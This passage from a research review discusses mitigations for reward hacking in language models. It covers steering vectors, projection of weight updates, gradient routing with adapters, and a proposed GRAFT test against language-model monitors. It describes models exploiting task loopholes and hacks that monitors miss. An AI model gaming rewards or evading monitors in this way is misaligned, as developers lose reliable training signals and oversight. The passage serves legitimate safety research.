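The vectors also affected untargeted behavior. On Qwen2.5-14B, steering against made-up answers reduced the trait only to 70 percent, but it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 91 to 6 percent. Steering against flattery in a Llama model slightly raised the success rate of harmful requests, from 8 to 12 percent. Each result comes from a single run, but the large side effect appeared in all three models tested. Steering vectors may not be precise enough to change one tendency without affecting others.

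### Training without a monitor

Projection can restrict weight updates during reward training without labels for individual hacks. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a 3-billion-weight model on clean solutions to mathematics problems. They recorded the main directions in which its weights changed, then kept only the part of each later update that lay along those directions.

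The reinforcement learning task contained a loophole. Under ordinary training, the model exploited it almost fully within about 50 steps, and its true score had fallen to zero after two passes through the data. When the method used five directions per table of weights, the score after two passes was 0.53, slightly above the best score under ordinary training. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary and say the method delays hacking. They did not test the same number of random directions for comparison, so some of the delay may come from restricting learning in general.

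A blog post that Ward and colleagues cite describes trying gradient routing without labels for the model's own attempts. The experiment used Qwen3-4B and programming problems with a loophole. Attempts were to be selected for routing using a steering vector derived from pairs of honest and cheating solutions. This seemed to work perfectly at first, but so did using a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves. The early hacks had come from another source, so almost any meaningful direction could be used to distinguish them from the model's own attempts.

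Without this flaw, no such vector identified hacks precisely enough. The author then used the cheating direction to set the starting weights of two adapters, with opposite signs, and let every attempt update both. The model hacked on 52.9 percent of attempts with both adapters and on 19.5 percent after the author removed one. But reversing the signs made little difference (the final model hacked on 22 percent), and there were only 32 test problems, so this is weak evidence that the chosen direction caused the reduction.

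### A test with realistic monitors

The monitors in GRAFT's reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules, and each task required only one response. A more convincing test would train a large model on long programming tasks and use another language model as the monitor, so that nobody had designed the monitor's blind spots. Researchers would need a more reliable way to identify hacks, kept out of training, as well as several runs per method and comparisons at equal task performance. Those comparisons should include penalties that developers update during training, since a fixed penalty is easy to beat.

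The same setup could show why GRAFT works. Researchers could insert a fixed number of missed hacks into every batch, so that reduced exploration could not explain the result. They would also have to insert honest solutions from the same source to avoid the flaw in the vampire experiment. They could then train with the removable adapter learning normally, frozen after it had learned the detected hacks, or absent. If the permanent adapter learned the missed hacks equally well in all three runs, GRAFT's protection would depend on the model not trying them. If a frozen removable adapter protected the permanent one as well as an adapter that kept learning, inoculation would be enough to explain the protection. If the adapter that kept learning gave more protection, the difference would point to absorption.

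Finally, researchers could delete the removable adapter and continue training the model by reward on the same tasks. If the model learned the missed hacks as quickly as one never trained with GRAFT, a developer would have to use GRAFT in every later round of reinforcement learning.
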